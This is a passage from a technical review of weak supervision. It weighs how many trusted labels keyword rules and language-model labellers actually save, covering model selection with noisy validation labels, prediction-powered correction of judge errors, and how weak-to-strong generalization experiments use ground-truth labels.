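Zhu and colleagues applied this to COSINE, to the reweighting method, and to plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Most of the models improved, and plain fine-tuning, the simplest method, gained the most. It then matched or beat the other two on all eight datasets, although it takes much less computing. The reweighting method gained the least, and with few trusted labels it got worse on Yelp and OntoNotes. It had already used the trusted labels to weight the training examples, so perhaps there was little left to learn from them.

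To see why the second stage works, Zhu and colleagues varied how often the trusted labels agreed with the weak labels for the same examples. Performance dropped substantially once more than 70% of them agreed, and the best share was around 50%. Training again on an example that a rule labelled correctly mostly reinforces what the model learned from the rule, including its mistakes, while training on an example that contradicts the rule corrects those mistakes. This may also explain why the gaps between methods shrink, since a few contradicting examples can remove from the simple model many of the errors that a sophisticated method removes in the first stage.

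With 50 trusted labels per class (500 sentences for the name-marking tasks), weak labels followed by continuous fine-tuning gained less than 1% over direct training on six of the eight datasets. Zhu and colleagues add that writing rules requires someone who knows the subject well enough to annotate and can also turn that knowledge into code. It may be quicker for that person to label a few hundred examples.

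Sophisticated methods added little over the simple two-stage recipe, even with as few as five labels per class. The separate conclusion that weak labels add little over trusted ones held only at the larger budgets.

### Replication and reply

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results on the six classification datasets, then argued that the results reflect easy datasets. The scores below are percentages, and "weak" means training on weak labels and using the trusted labels only for validation.

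| Dataset | Gold-only, 5 per class | Weak, 5 | Continuous fine-tuning, 5 | Gold-only, 50 per class | Weak, 50 | Continuous fine-tuning, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| IMDb | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| TREC | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| ChemProt | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
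| SemEval | 74.7 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 91.6 |

(SemEval's validation set has only about 20 examples per class, so its figures for 50 must use fewer.)

With five labels per class, weak supervision beats direct training on all six datasets, by 6 to 19 points. With 50 per class, direct training wins on all six. Continuous fine-tuning then closes the gap, and it stays three points ahead of direct training on ChemProt and six points ahead on SemEval. The replication's results favor weak labels slightly more than the original's, but the pattern is the same. On four of the six datasets, direct training overtakes weak supervision at fewer than 200 trusted labels in total.

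Those datasets have between two and ten classes, mostly of similar size, and nobody needs special training to tell a good film review from a bad one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues built a new benchmark, BoxWRENCH, from tasks they consider more realistic. Three of them matter most here:

- Banking77 sorts customers' questions to a bank into 77 types.
- Amazon31 sorts product reviews into 31 categories.
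- Claude9 looks for eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service, with a ninth class for everything else. More than 90% of the sentences belong to one class.

They trained on a majority vote of the rules, used the validation labels for early stopping, and then continued training on those labels. The gold-only baseline followed the recipe of Zhu and colleagues. The crossover is the point where this baseline matches the better of the two models that use weak labels. It was above 1,000 labels on Banking77 and Amazon31, and there was none on Claude9 within the 200 labels available. The weakly supervised models weren't tuned thoroughly, so weak supervision could do somewhat better.

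Part of the difference comes from the number of classes. Banking77's 1,000 validation labels come to 13 per class, so a crossover "above 1,000" there means above 13 per class. Zhu and colleagues found the crossover at roughly 10 per class on most tasks, so the two studies' results are closer than their titles suggest. Tasks with many classes need more gold labels because each class needs its own examples, but each class also needs its own rules, and Banking77 has 209 rules.

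The Claude9 result depends on class imbalance. Among 200 randomly chosen sentences, fewer than about 20 belong to the eight rare classes. A gold-only model therefore has few examples of rare clauses to learn from, whereas a rule can find them throughout the training set. With 200 trusted labels, continuous fine-tuning reached a macro-F1 of 58.2, against 34.7 for direct training. Macro-F1 averages the score over the nine classes, so rare ones count as much as the common one. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 91.4% and 91.3%, because a model can score over 90% without finding a single rare clause. Someone who wants to find unfair clauses will care about macro-F1, but they would probably also search for suspicious sentences to label instead of drawing them at random, which would make the gold-only baseline stronger.

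Better rules also raised the crossover. For ChemProt, Zhang, Cai and colleagues rewrote the old rules with help from a doctoral student in neuroscience. One old rule, meant to catch "not", also matched "notable". Some of the new rules check how far apart the chemical and the protein are in the text. When the new rules gave an answer, they were right 63% of the time, up from 55%, although they covered slightly fewer examples. Measured by F1, the crossover rose from about 800 labels to 1,600.

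BoxWRENCH also supports one of the conclusions it tests, because COSINE and another specialised method, ARS2, didn't consistently improve on the majority vote. The strong results come from the two-stage recipe that Zhu and colleagues had recommended as a baseline.

### Counting the labels behind the rules

Zhang, Cai and colleagues looked at 250 correctly labelled training examples to write the rules for Amazon31. They used 250 more for the new ChemProt rules and 24 for Claude9. The Banking77 rules came from an earlier study that also used 250. Their crossover plots count only validation labels, so the budget must also include the examples used to write the rules.

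Whether this matters depends on how many trusted labels the rules save. One can estimate the saving from the published scores by finding how many labels the gold-only baseline needs to match a given result, interpolating linearly between its scores where necessary. The scores are accuracies, except for Claude9, where they are macro-F1.

| Dataset (labels used to write the rules) | Validation labels | Score with continuous fine-tuning | Labels gold-only needs to match it | Labels saved |
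|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (250) | 62 | 56.5 | about 245 | about 185 |
| | 250 | 75.2 | 500 | 250 |
| | 500 | 82.2 | about 860 | about 360 |
| Amazon31 (250) | 363 | 68.5 | about 590 | about 225 |
| | 1,451 | 74.3 | about 1,780 | about 330 |
| | 2,902 | 77.1 | about 3,405 | about 505 |
| ChemProt, new rules (250) | 100 | 62.5 | about 280 | about 180 |
| | 401 | 72.6 | about 590 | about 190 |
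| | 803 | 77.8 | about 895 | about 90 |
| Claude9 (24) | 12 | 15.3 | about 43 | about 31 |
| | 50 | 34.5 | about 200 | about 150 |
| | 100 | 48.3 | more than 200 | more than 100 |

On Banking77, the rules save about as many labels as it takes to write them. With 500 trusted labels in total, direct training and weak supervision both reach 75.2%. Direct training is better with fewer than about 375, and weak supervision leads by one or two points with 750. Weak supervision does worse with small budgets because a project with only 300 labels would use nearly all of them to write the rules. This reverses the usual picture, in which weak labels help most when trusted ones are scarcest.

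Amazon31 becomes roughly a tie, with the two approaches within about half a point of each other at the budgets where one can compare them. The original lead was small anyway. At 1,451 validation labels it was 0.7 points, so a crossover far to the right mostly reflects two curves that run almost on top of each other. On ChemProt, the rules never earn back their 250 labels in accuracy. (An appendix lists a much weaker gold-only baseline for ChemProt, at 61.3% with all 1,607 labels, but this conflicts with the 81.6% in the main results and with the replication above, so it is probably an error.)

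Continuous fine-tuning keeps a clear advantage on Claude9, where it needs 74 labels, including 24 for the rules, to match a gold-only model trained on all 200. Twenty-four random sentences would contain only about two unfair clauses, so most of the knowledge in those rules must have come from their author, a law graduate student.

A developer could narrow the gap by using the same 250 examples to write rules, decide when to stop training, and fine-tune. Those examples would then count only once, and the published curves could be valid from 250 labels upwards. Zhang, Cai and colleagues didn't test this, since they drew the rule-writing examples from the training set and the validation labels from elsewhere. Reusing the examples might work less well than it sounds, because people write rules to fit the examples in front of them. The rules would therefore agree with those examples unusually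 often, and Zhu and colleagues found that models learn least from examples that agree with the rules.

Reuse can also make rules worth the labels used to write them. MASSIVE18, another task in the benchmark, sorts requests to a voice assistant into 18 types and has parallel versions in 52 languages. Zhang, Cai and colleagues machine-translated Chinese and Japanese requests into English and applied the existing English rules to produce weak labels. The crossover came at over 1,000 trusted labels in each language. For Norwegian, they assumed that only 20% of the unlabelled text was available and filled in the rest with translations from English, and the crossover came above 1,500. When one set of rules serves several languages, the labels used to write it add little to each language's total. But trusted English examples can be translated too, and a gold-only model trained on those translations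 would have been a useful comparison.

### Language models as the weak labellers

Zhu and colleagues say they didn't test weak labels from language models. In many projects these labels are now an alternative to keyword rules, and they cover every example, whereas a typical rule covers few. The closest test is in Mallen and Belrose's *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024). A small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, labels yes-or-no versions of question-answering tasks. A larger one, Llama-3 8B, trains on those labels and then on trusted ones, which is the same method as continuous fine-tuning. Both stages use early stopping, and Mallen and Belrose count the validation labels as well as the training labels.

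They priced trusted labels at $1 and weak labels at $0.10, then looked for the best way to split a fixed budget between them. Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels. Between about $256 and $512, a mixture was best. With $257, the best mixture had about nine weak labels for every trusted one, or about 1,200 weak and 135 trusted, and gave 77% accuracy. From around $1,000 upwards, it was best to spend all or almost all of the budget on trusted labels.

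A threshold of 1,000 trusted labels for a two-class task is much higher than the 20 or so that Zhu and colleagues found on most two-class data. Mallen and Belrose's tasks are harder, and their weak labels are probably better than those from keyword rules. The small model that produced the weak labels was first trained on 8,000 correctly labelled examples for each task, which Mallen and Belrose leave out of the budget. They also tuned the learning rates on correct labels from two datasets.

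The threshold seems to fall as models improve. On a version of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 to 1,024 trusted examples didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew but brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after fine-tuning on 10 examples, so weak labels could add almost nothing. Its developer may have prepared it for such questions in other ways, so this result is only weak evidence about size. It does suggest that crossovers measured with RoBERTa may be too high for current models on tasks they already understand.

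Two studies from late 2026 compare language-model labels with human ones more directly. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) used labels from Llama-3.3-70B to train smaller classifiers. With equal numbers of training examples, every classifier did better when trained on human labels. The gap narrowed when the classifiers trained on the full set of machine labels. Mixing the two kinds beat machine labels alone but rarely beat human labels alone, much as Zhu and colleagues found with rules at larger budgets. The machine labels also depended on trusted labels, because the study picked Llama from several candidates by their scores on a human-labelled set.

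*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), on international accounting standards, is more favourable. It trained search models on either 1,616 pairs of texts that humans had matched or 4,930 that three language models had matched unanimously. The human pairs did slightly better on regulations that appeared in training. On regulations that didn't, the machine pairs led by 40% to 36% with one model and 48% to 32% with another. All the confidence intervals overlap, and the test had only 25 unseen regulations, so the larger lead amounts to four regulations. The results are consistent with equal quality or with a sizeable difference in either direction.

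The usual remedies for poor machine labels require trusted labels. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) points out that rewriting the prompt and tuning hyperparameters both "rely on human labels for comparison". A developer who does either should run the gold-only test with those labels.

The test applies equally when trusted labels train a filter. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether its answer is right, then teach a stronger model using only the answers this filter accepts. On chess puzzles, the largest student solved 44.1%, against 39.9% for the same model trained on an equal number of correct answers. When they replaced the weak answers on the selected puzzles with the correct ones, the score was 43.6%, so most of the gain came from the filter's selection of puzzles.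 But the filter needed its own correctly labelled puzzles from the same collection, and the main comparison doesn't include a student trained directly on those puzzles.

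## Selecting with weak labels to save trusted ones

A developer could select a model without trusted labels by holding out some of the weak labels and keeping the model that agrees with them most often. Weak labels don't count toward the trusted-label budget, so if this worked as well as selecting with trusted labels, a method would need no trusted labels for selection. Whether it works depends mostly on the kind of errors in the weak labels.

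### Random errors

Chen and colleagues argue theoretically for validating on weak labels. They assume that the chance of each error depends only on an example's true class, so a blurry photograph of a cat is no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. They also assume that, within each class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong label. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, this second assumption holds even if almost 90% of the labels are wrong. Under both assumptions, a perfect classifier, if one exists, matches more of the weak labels than any other classifier.

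The two-class case shows why. Suppose a share η of the weak labels is wrong at random, and a model has true accuracy a. The model matches a weak label when both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − η), or when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)η. Its accuracy against the weak labels is therefore

noisy accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = (1 − 2η)a + η

As long as η is below one half, the better model has the higher noisy accuracy. With η = 0.3, a model that is 90% accurate scores 66% on average on the noisy labels and one that is 85% accurate scores 64%, so the gap shrinks from five points to two.

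A smaller gap takes more examples to detect. When two models disagree in a two-class task, exactly one of them matches the label, whether or not the label is right. Weak labels therefore leave the share of examples that separate the models unchanged and shrink only the gap. For two models that differ on 10% of examples, with a true gap of five points, the earlier formula for a statistically significant difference gives:

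| Share of labels wrong | Average measured gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 150 |
| 10% | 4 points | 240 |
| 20% | 3 points | 420 |
| 30% | 2 points | 960 |
| 40% | 1 point | 3,840 |

The number of labels needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2η)², so at η = 0.3 it takes about six weak labels to replace one trusted label. Mallen and Belrose priced ten weak labels the same as one trusted label. At those prices, weak validation labels are the better buy as long as no more than about a third of them are wrong. A developer who just picks the higher-scoring model also needs fewer labels. With 250 labels, the chance of picking the better of these two models is 99% if the labels are trusted and 84% if they are weak.

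Chen and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 weak validation labels, a model's score is very unlikely to exceed its noisy accuracy by more than 4.8 points. They consider this tight, but it is an error in noisy accuracy. At η = 0.3, the corresponding error in true accuracy is 4.8 / 0.4 = 12 points.

Their theorem also covers only the best possible classifier. It doesn't guarantee the right order for two imperfect models, and the order can be wrong when errors are more common in one class than in the other. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and a rule misses a random 40% of the spam but never flags a genuine message. One filter catches 95% of spam and lets through 80% of genuine messages, so it is 87.5% accurate. Another catches 70% of spam and lets through 95% of genuine messages, so it is 82.5% accurate. Against the rule's labels, the better filter scores 69.5% and the worse one 74.5%.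 The theorem still holds, because a perfect filter would score 80%, but developers rarely have a perfect filter among their options.

Weak labels can work very well for choosing when to stop training. Chen and colleagues corrupted 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, held out 5,000 of the corrupted examples, and kept the checkpoint whose predictions best matched their labels. Its test accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 74.2% for the last checkpoint. When they changed 40% of the labels in certain classes to similar classes, such as deer to horse, choosing the checkpoint this way raised accuracy from 79.5% to 89.1%. Co-teaching, in which two networks pick out probably correct training examples for each other, already resists memorising errors, and choosing the checkpoint this way added only 0.2 points to its accuracy under random noise.

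They also tested this on Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors. The checkpoint chosen with 14,000 trusted labels reached 69.0%, and the one chosen with 14,000 weak labels reached 69.1%. Using weak labels did no harm here, but selecting with either kind gained only about one point over using the last checkpoint.

### Errors that a model can learn

Holding out weak labels works when their errors are random, because a network that memorises the errors in its training set can't predict those in the validation set. But a keyword rule makes the same mistakes in both sets, so a model that learns them during training will also match them in validation.

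Suppose a rule labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 30% of them wrong, mostly sarcastic ones. A developer uses 1,000 held-out reviews with the rule's labels to compare two checkpoints. The early checkpoint has learned what a positive review generally looks like, while the late one has learned to imitate the rule.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 700 reviews where the rule is right | 595 | 665 |
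| Correct on the 300 reviews where the rule is wrong | 255 | 15 |
| True accuracy | 85% | 68% |
| Agreement with the rule | 64% | 95% |

The developer keeps the late checkpoint and loses 17 points of accuracy. A larger validation set wouldn't help, because the scores accurately measure agreement with the weak labels rather than with the true ones.

To see what goes wrong in general, let Δ_r be one model's lead over another on examples where the weak label is right, and Δ_w its lead where the weak label is wrong. With two classes,

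true gap = (1 − η)Δ_r + ηΔ_w

measured gap = (1 − η)Δ_r − ηΔ_w

When a model is right and the weak label is wrong, validation counts the model's answer as a mistake. Random label errors do little damage because a model is then about as accurate where the label is wrong as where it is right. Δ_w therefore equals Δ_r, and the measured gap is (1 − 2η) times the true one.

Selection with weak labels probably did no better than random settings in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues because the same rules had labelled both the training and validation sets. An exact copy of the rules would therefore have got the highest possible score, despite being no better than the rules. Because RoBERTa drifted towards the weak labels during training, choosing the checkpoint that agrees best with the rules would tend to select a late one, much as a developer with no validation set would. Weak-to-strong training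 carries the same risk if a developer uses one weak model's labels both to train the strong model and to decide when to stop.

The theory offers a partial check. If the weak labels' errors are random within each class, no model can match more than a share 1 − η of those labels, except by luck in a small sample. The late checkpoint matches 95%, far above the limit of 70%, so the errors can't be random. But a developer needs some trusted labels to estimate η, and a score below the limit doesn't prove that the errors are harmless.

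### Clean and noisy validation compared

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, give an example in which scores well below the limit still mislead. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and made 40% of the labels wrong in both the training and validation sets, with errors that depended on the image. A network pretrained on unlabelled images matched 46.5% of the noisy validation labels, and a co-teaching network matched 45.9%. Against correct labels, the co-teaching network scored 69.9% and the pretrained network 65.8%.

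If the errors had been spread evenly over the ten classes, the true accuracies would have given noisy scores of about 43.3% for co-teaching and 41.0% for the pretrained network. The actual noisy scores were 2.6 and 5.5 points higher, respectively, because both networks agreed with wrong labels more often than evenly spread errors would produce. The pretrained network reproduced more of the errors, which more than offset its lower true accuracy. Bernhardt and colleagues offer this pair as an illustration, so it is evidence that such reversals occur but doesn't show that they are common.

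Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison in *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, which studies methods that learn from extra information about the annotation process, such as how long an annotator took, that is available only during training. They normally chose hyperparameters and checkpoints with noisy labels, but repeated the study with correct validation labels and, separately, without early stopping. For the noisiest version of each dataset, the table shows their test accuracies averaged over five methods, two of which are baselines without the extra information.

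| Dataset | Training labels wrong | Validation examples | Without early stopping | Noisy validation | Clean validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 40% | 1,000 | 69.4 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 1,000 | 57.7 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10H | 65% | 400 | 50.7 | 55.4 | 59.8 |
| ImageNet-PI | 84% | about 12,800 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 51.7 |

On CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, noisy validation gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit of clean validation without using any trusted labels. The noisy labels come from human annotators, whose errors are not random, so selection with weak labels can evidently work even when the errors have some structure. Using 1,000 trusted labels on CIFAR-10N would have added about one more point. On ImageNet-PI, where the labels come from other neural networks, neither kind of validation mattered much because the last checkpoint was about as good as any other.

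CIFAR-10H is the exception, where noisy validation brought only about half the benefit and 400 trusted labels added more than four points. Chance probably contributed, because the validation set was small and most of its labels were wrong, but the study doesn't separate the effect of chance from that of structured errors.

The choice of validation labels also affected which method looked best. With noisy validation, the two leading methods on CIFAR-10H, TRAM and approximate full marginalisation, were nearly tied at 64.9% and 64.0%. With clean validation, approximate full marginalisation led by 70.6% to 67.7%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that their main findings about when the extra information helps held either way.

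A developer who doesn't trust the weak validation labels can have annotators correct some of them. Bernhardt and colleagues train a model on the noisy data and send annotators the examples where its confident prediction differs from the given label. In simulations on CIFAR-10H and chest X-rays, an ordinary network used this way brought the share of correct labels to 90% with 2.5 to 3 times fewer new annotations than random checking. Each reviewed image counts as a trusted label in the budget, and ambiguous images need several annotations each. A model that has learned a systematic error may not flag the labels that contain it. Those labels are the most likely to mislead selection, so some random checking is still worthwhile.

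### Selecting with several candidate labels

In partial-label learning, each training example comes with a set of candidate labels, and the developer doesn't know which one is correct. A face in a news photograph, for instance, might belong to anyone named in the caption. Yet Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) write in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* that developers choose hyperparameters for most algorithms in the field using correctly labelled validation data. They ask why anyone with such data wouldn't train on it, as Oliver and colleagues had earlier asked about semi-supervised learning.

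They describe three ways to choose a model:

| Criterion | What it measures | What it requires | Trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering rate | How often the predicted label is among the candidates | Wrong candidates that join the set at random | None |
| Approximated accuracy | The same, but with each covered prediction scored by its share of the model's probability among the candidates | Candidate sets that give no further hint about which member is correct, and accurate model probabilities | None |
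| Oracle accuracy | How often the predicted label is correct | True labels for the validation set | The whole validation set |

The covering rate behaves much like noisy accuracy. If each wrong label joins the candidate set with probability p, a model with accuracy a has an expected covering rate of (1 − p)a + p. The better model still scores higher, but the accuracy gap between two models is multiplied by 1 − p. The covering rate also fails for a similar reason. If most captions name the president along with somebody less famous, a model that labels every face as the president will predict a label in the candidate set most of the time.

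Approximated accuracy can handle many candidate sets that aren't random. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.2, and both are candidates, its prediction of "cat" scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Because the score depends partly on the model's own probabilities, an overconfident model scores too high. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama warn that the criterion may be unreliable early in training and for algorithms whose outputs aren't meant as probabilities.

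For oracle accuracy, they allow the true labels to be used only once per hyperparameter setting, at the last checkpoint. In their benchmark, PLENCH, each algorithm gets 20 random settings per data split, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps. On a dataset with 10,000 training steps, a developer can choose among 20 models with oracle accuracy and among 200 with either of the other two criteria. This limits how much the developer can gain from the true labels, but it doesn't reduce the trusted-label budget.

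Using PLENCH, which covers 11 real-world datasets, Wang, Niu and Sugiyama concluded that researchers had often underestimated early, simple algorithms, which can outperform many later, more complicated ones. They attribute the underestimation to unequal model selection and inconsistent experimental settings.

### Correcting automatic labels with a few trusted ones

Many developers now use a language model to judge the answers of other models. These judgements are weak labels, and their errors are rarely random. A developer can estimate these errors by collecting trusted labels for a small random sample of the answers and comparing them with the model's judgements.

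Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, build on this idea, known as prediction-powered inference. Take N examples with automatic labels only and n examples with both kinds. The estimated error rate of a model is

(average error on the N automatic labels) + (average of true error minus automatic error on the n trusted examples)

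The second term removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause. In the film-review example, the early checkpoint appears to be wrong 36% of the time, and the correction is −21 points on average, giving 15%. The late checkpoint appears to be wrong 5% of the time, and the correction is +27 points, giving 32%, so the early checkpoint now correctly ranks ahead of the late one.

Removing the bias doesn't always save trusted labels. With 100 trusted labels and plenty of automatic ones, the corrected estimate for the early checkpoint has a standard error of about 5.1 points, compared with 3.6 from the trusted labels alone. The corrected estimate is worse because the rule that produces the automatic labels is wrong 30% of the time, which adds more noise than information. If the rule were wrong only 5% of the time, at random, the standard error would fall to 2.2 points, and a developer would need only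 about 38% as many trusted labels for the same precision. For a model that is 85% accurate, automatic labels help only if their random error rate is below roughly 14%.

The judge's error rate is usually unknown in advance. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) therefore introduces R-AutoEval+, which multiplies the automatic labels' contribution by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. At 0, the method uses only the trusted labels, and at 1, it applies the full formula above. The estimate is unbiased at every value of ρ, so the method can try several values at once and shift weight towards those that work best.

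It uses these estimates to test whether a setting's error rate, or risk, is below a limit α that the developer chose. The test works like a series of bets that the risk is within the limit. The total starts at 1, and each trusted example i multiplies it by 1 − μ(ℓ_i − α), where ℓ_i is the example's corrected loss and μ is the size of the bet. With ρ = 0, α = 0.3 and μ = 1, a correct answer multiplies the total by 1.3 and a wrong one by 0.3. If the true risk is above the limit, the bets lose money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.1, the developer can approve the setting once the total reaches 10, for example after nine correct answers in a row. With 20 candidate settings, a simple correction for multiple tests raises the target to 200, which would take 21 correct answers in a row.

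The guarantee assumes that the trusted and automatic examples are random draws from the population on which the model will later run. It also applies only to the risk limit. The method finds settings that meet this limit but doesn't identify the most accurate one. The developer then chooses among them by another criterion, such as cost.

Farzaneh and Simeone demonstrate the method on 20 settings for a program that schedules wireless traffic, 16 of which meet the limit. With 80 trusted labels, relying fully on the automatic labels approved 94% of the good settings, compared with 59% for trusted labels alone, and R-AutoEval+ soon caught up with full reliance. But they simulated the automatic judge from the true results. Each corrected observation is one tenth the observed loss and nine tenths the true risk, which the method is supposed to estimate. No real judge could supply the true risk,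 so the example shows roughly the most that automatic labels could save.

Park and colleagues tested real language-model judges. They looked for the most compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that would lose no more than 10% in performance on trivia questions, with a larger Llama model as the judge. Choosing by the judge alone led to models that lost more than 10%, and the worse the judge, the larger the loss. With 100 to 300 trusted labels, R-AutoEval+ stayed within the limit. When the judge was good, it found smaller models than a method using only the trusted labels, and when the judge was poor, it did about as well as that method. In theory, it needs no more trusted labels than the better of the two simpler methods, though the proof applies only when δ is small enough.

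In another experiment, they used 200 trusted labels to find the shortest of 25 candidate prompts that met an accuracy requirement. The full budget is somewhat larger than 200 because it also includes the labels they used from a separate set. The judge's own prompt contained between one and seven solved examples from that set, and a program used labels from it to write the 25 candidates.

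## Ground-truth labels in weak-to-strong experiments

A developer who corrects automatic labels with a few hundred trusted ones must be able to collect those trusted labels. Weak-to-strong experiments imitate a situation where this may be impossible because people are supervising an AI system on tasks too hard for them to judge. A small language model stands in for the people and a large one for the system. If researchers use trusted labels to choose the large model's settings, the experiment includes help that wouldn't exist in the situation it imitates. This is a more serious problem than failing to count those labels in the budget.

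Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the set-up at OpenAI. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Use the weak supervisor's predictions to label new examples, and fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is called the strong ceiling.

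The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

PGR is 0 when the student matches its supervisor, 1 (or 100%) when it matches the ceiling, and negative when it does worse than its supervisor.

### How a small gain in accuracy becomes a large gain in PGR

Because PGR divides by the gap, the same improvement raises PGR more when the gap is narrow. For example, in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same large model, Qwen-14B, on science questions from the SciQ dataset with two different weak supervisors. Their method beat one of their baselines by 1.1 percentage points with each supervisor.

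| Weak supervisor | Weak accuracy | Ceiling | Baseline student | Student with the new method | Gain in accuracy | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7 | 93.4 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 93.4 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

All these scores are multiples of 0.1, which suggests a test set of 1,000 examples. If so, 11 examples account for the 11.5 PGR points.

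A larger gain in accuracy can come with a lower PGR. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two stronger image models. One student improved on AlexNet by 4.1 points and had a PGR of 57.8%. The other improved by 7.6 points but had a PGR of 41.5%, because its ceiling was much higher.

The ceiling is another trained model, not a true upper limit, and its score depends on its tuning. Suppose the weak supervisor is 60% accurate and the student 75%. With a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 75%. If better tuning raises the ceiling to 85%, the PGR falls to 60%, although the student hasn't changed.

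### Measuring a student and choosing one

Computing performance gap recovered (PGR) takes many trusted labels. The labels used to train the strong ceiling model and to score the weak supervisor, student and ceiling don't affect the student, so they don't count toward its trusted-label budget. The labels used to train the weak supervisor don't count either, as long as it stands in for human supervisors.

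An experimenter can easily end up using the same test set to select a student as well as to measure it. For example, computing PGR for 16 students and reporting the highest uses the test labels for both purposes, whereas computing it for a single finished student uses them only for measurement.

### Tuning and stopping in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

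In "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", Burns et al. stopped training on the language tasks according to the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels, so stopping required no trusted labels. For chess and reward modelling, they used no early stopping and trained for five passes over the data and one pass, respectively. They tuned hyperparameters only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language datasets. They say in a footnote that they evaluated students against ground truth "many times" while developing their methods, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

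The selection labels for those held-out tasks came from other tasks. The headline figures are medians over all 22 datasets, both tuned and untuned, but the appendix identifies the eight and plots each dataset separately.

Burns and colleagues also measured the benefit of a perfect stopping rule by choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the ground-truth test labels. In the language tasks, this raised PGR by about 15 points over the last checkpoint and by about 10 over stopping on weak labels, so stopping on weak labels gave about a third of the possible benefit. In reward modelling, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, ground-truth stopping added about 5 points. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are slightly too high, because the best of many noisy test scores is partly luck.

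The weak-to-strong paper describes early stopping on ground-truth labels as cheating and says it "does not constitute a valid method". Nobody would have those labels for a task that people can't evaluate. Yet OpenAI's announcement, *weak to strong generalization*, lists "optimal early stopping" among the approaches that showed promise. Someone who read only the announcement could easily take it for a usable method rather than an upper bound on what early stopping can achieve.

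### Why the stopping point matters, and how the confidence loss reduces its effect

When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the first pass over the data. The student was learning the pattern of the supervisor's errors, which carries over to new examples. It can't have been memorising individual examples, since it hadn't yet trained on any of them twice. When Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones at the same rate, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

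More weak labels don't necessarily solve this. In a small simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 2,000 weakly labelled examples ended up better than its supervisor. One trained on 20,000 also generalised well early on, but got worse with further training.

Burns and colleagues' main remedy for the language tasks was a "confidence loss", which mixes each weak label with the student's own current answer. Let w be the probability that the weak supervisor gives to "yes", and let s be the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The student then trains towards

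target = (1 − α)w + αs

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3. If the student's rounded prediction has a weight of α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training no longer pushes the student away from "yes". The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training. The student therefore learns the task mainly from the weak labels at first, and the greater weight on its own predictions later keeps it from starting to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

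The confidence loss makes the choice of checkpoint less important because later checkpoints are no longer so much worse than the best one. For large gaps between supervisor and student, ground-truth stopping beat weak-label stopping by about 15 PGR points with ordinary training but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. This gain was far larger than the gain from ground-truth stopping, and choosing a checkpoint required no trusted labels from the held-out tasks.

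Some information from trusted labels may still have entered through the loss itself. Burns and colleagues set the maximum α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They don't explain how they chose the separate value for the largest students, which were larger than the models they tuned on. They also rounded predictions so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". This rule suits balanced classes, and they had used the true labels to balance the classes. They report that the rule made little difference in most cases but helped a lot in a few.

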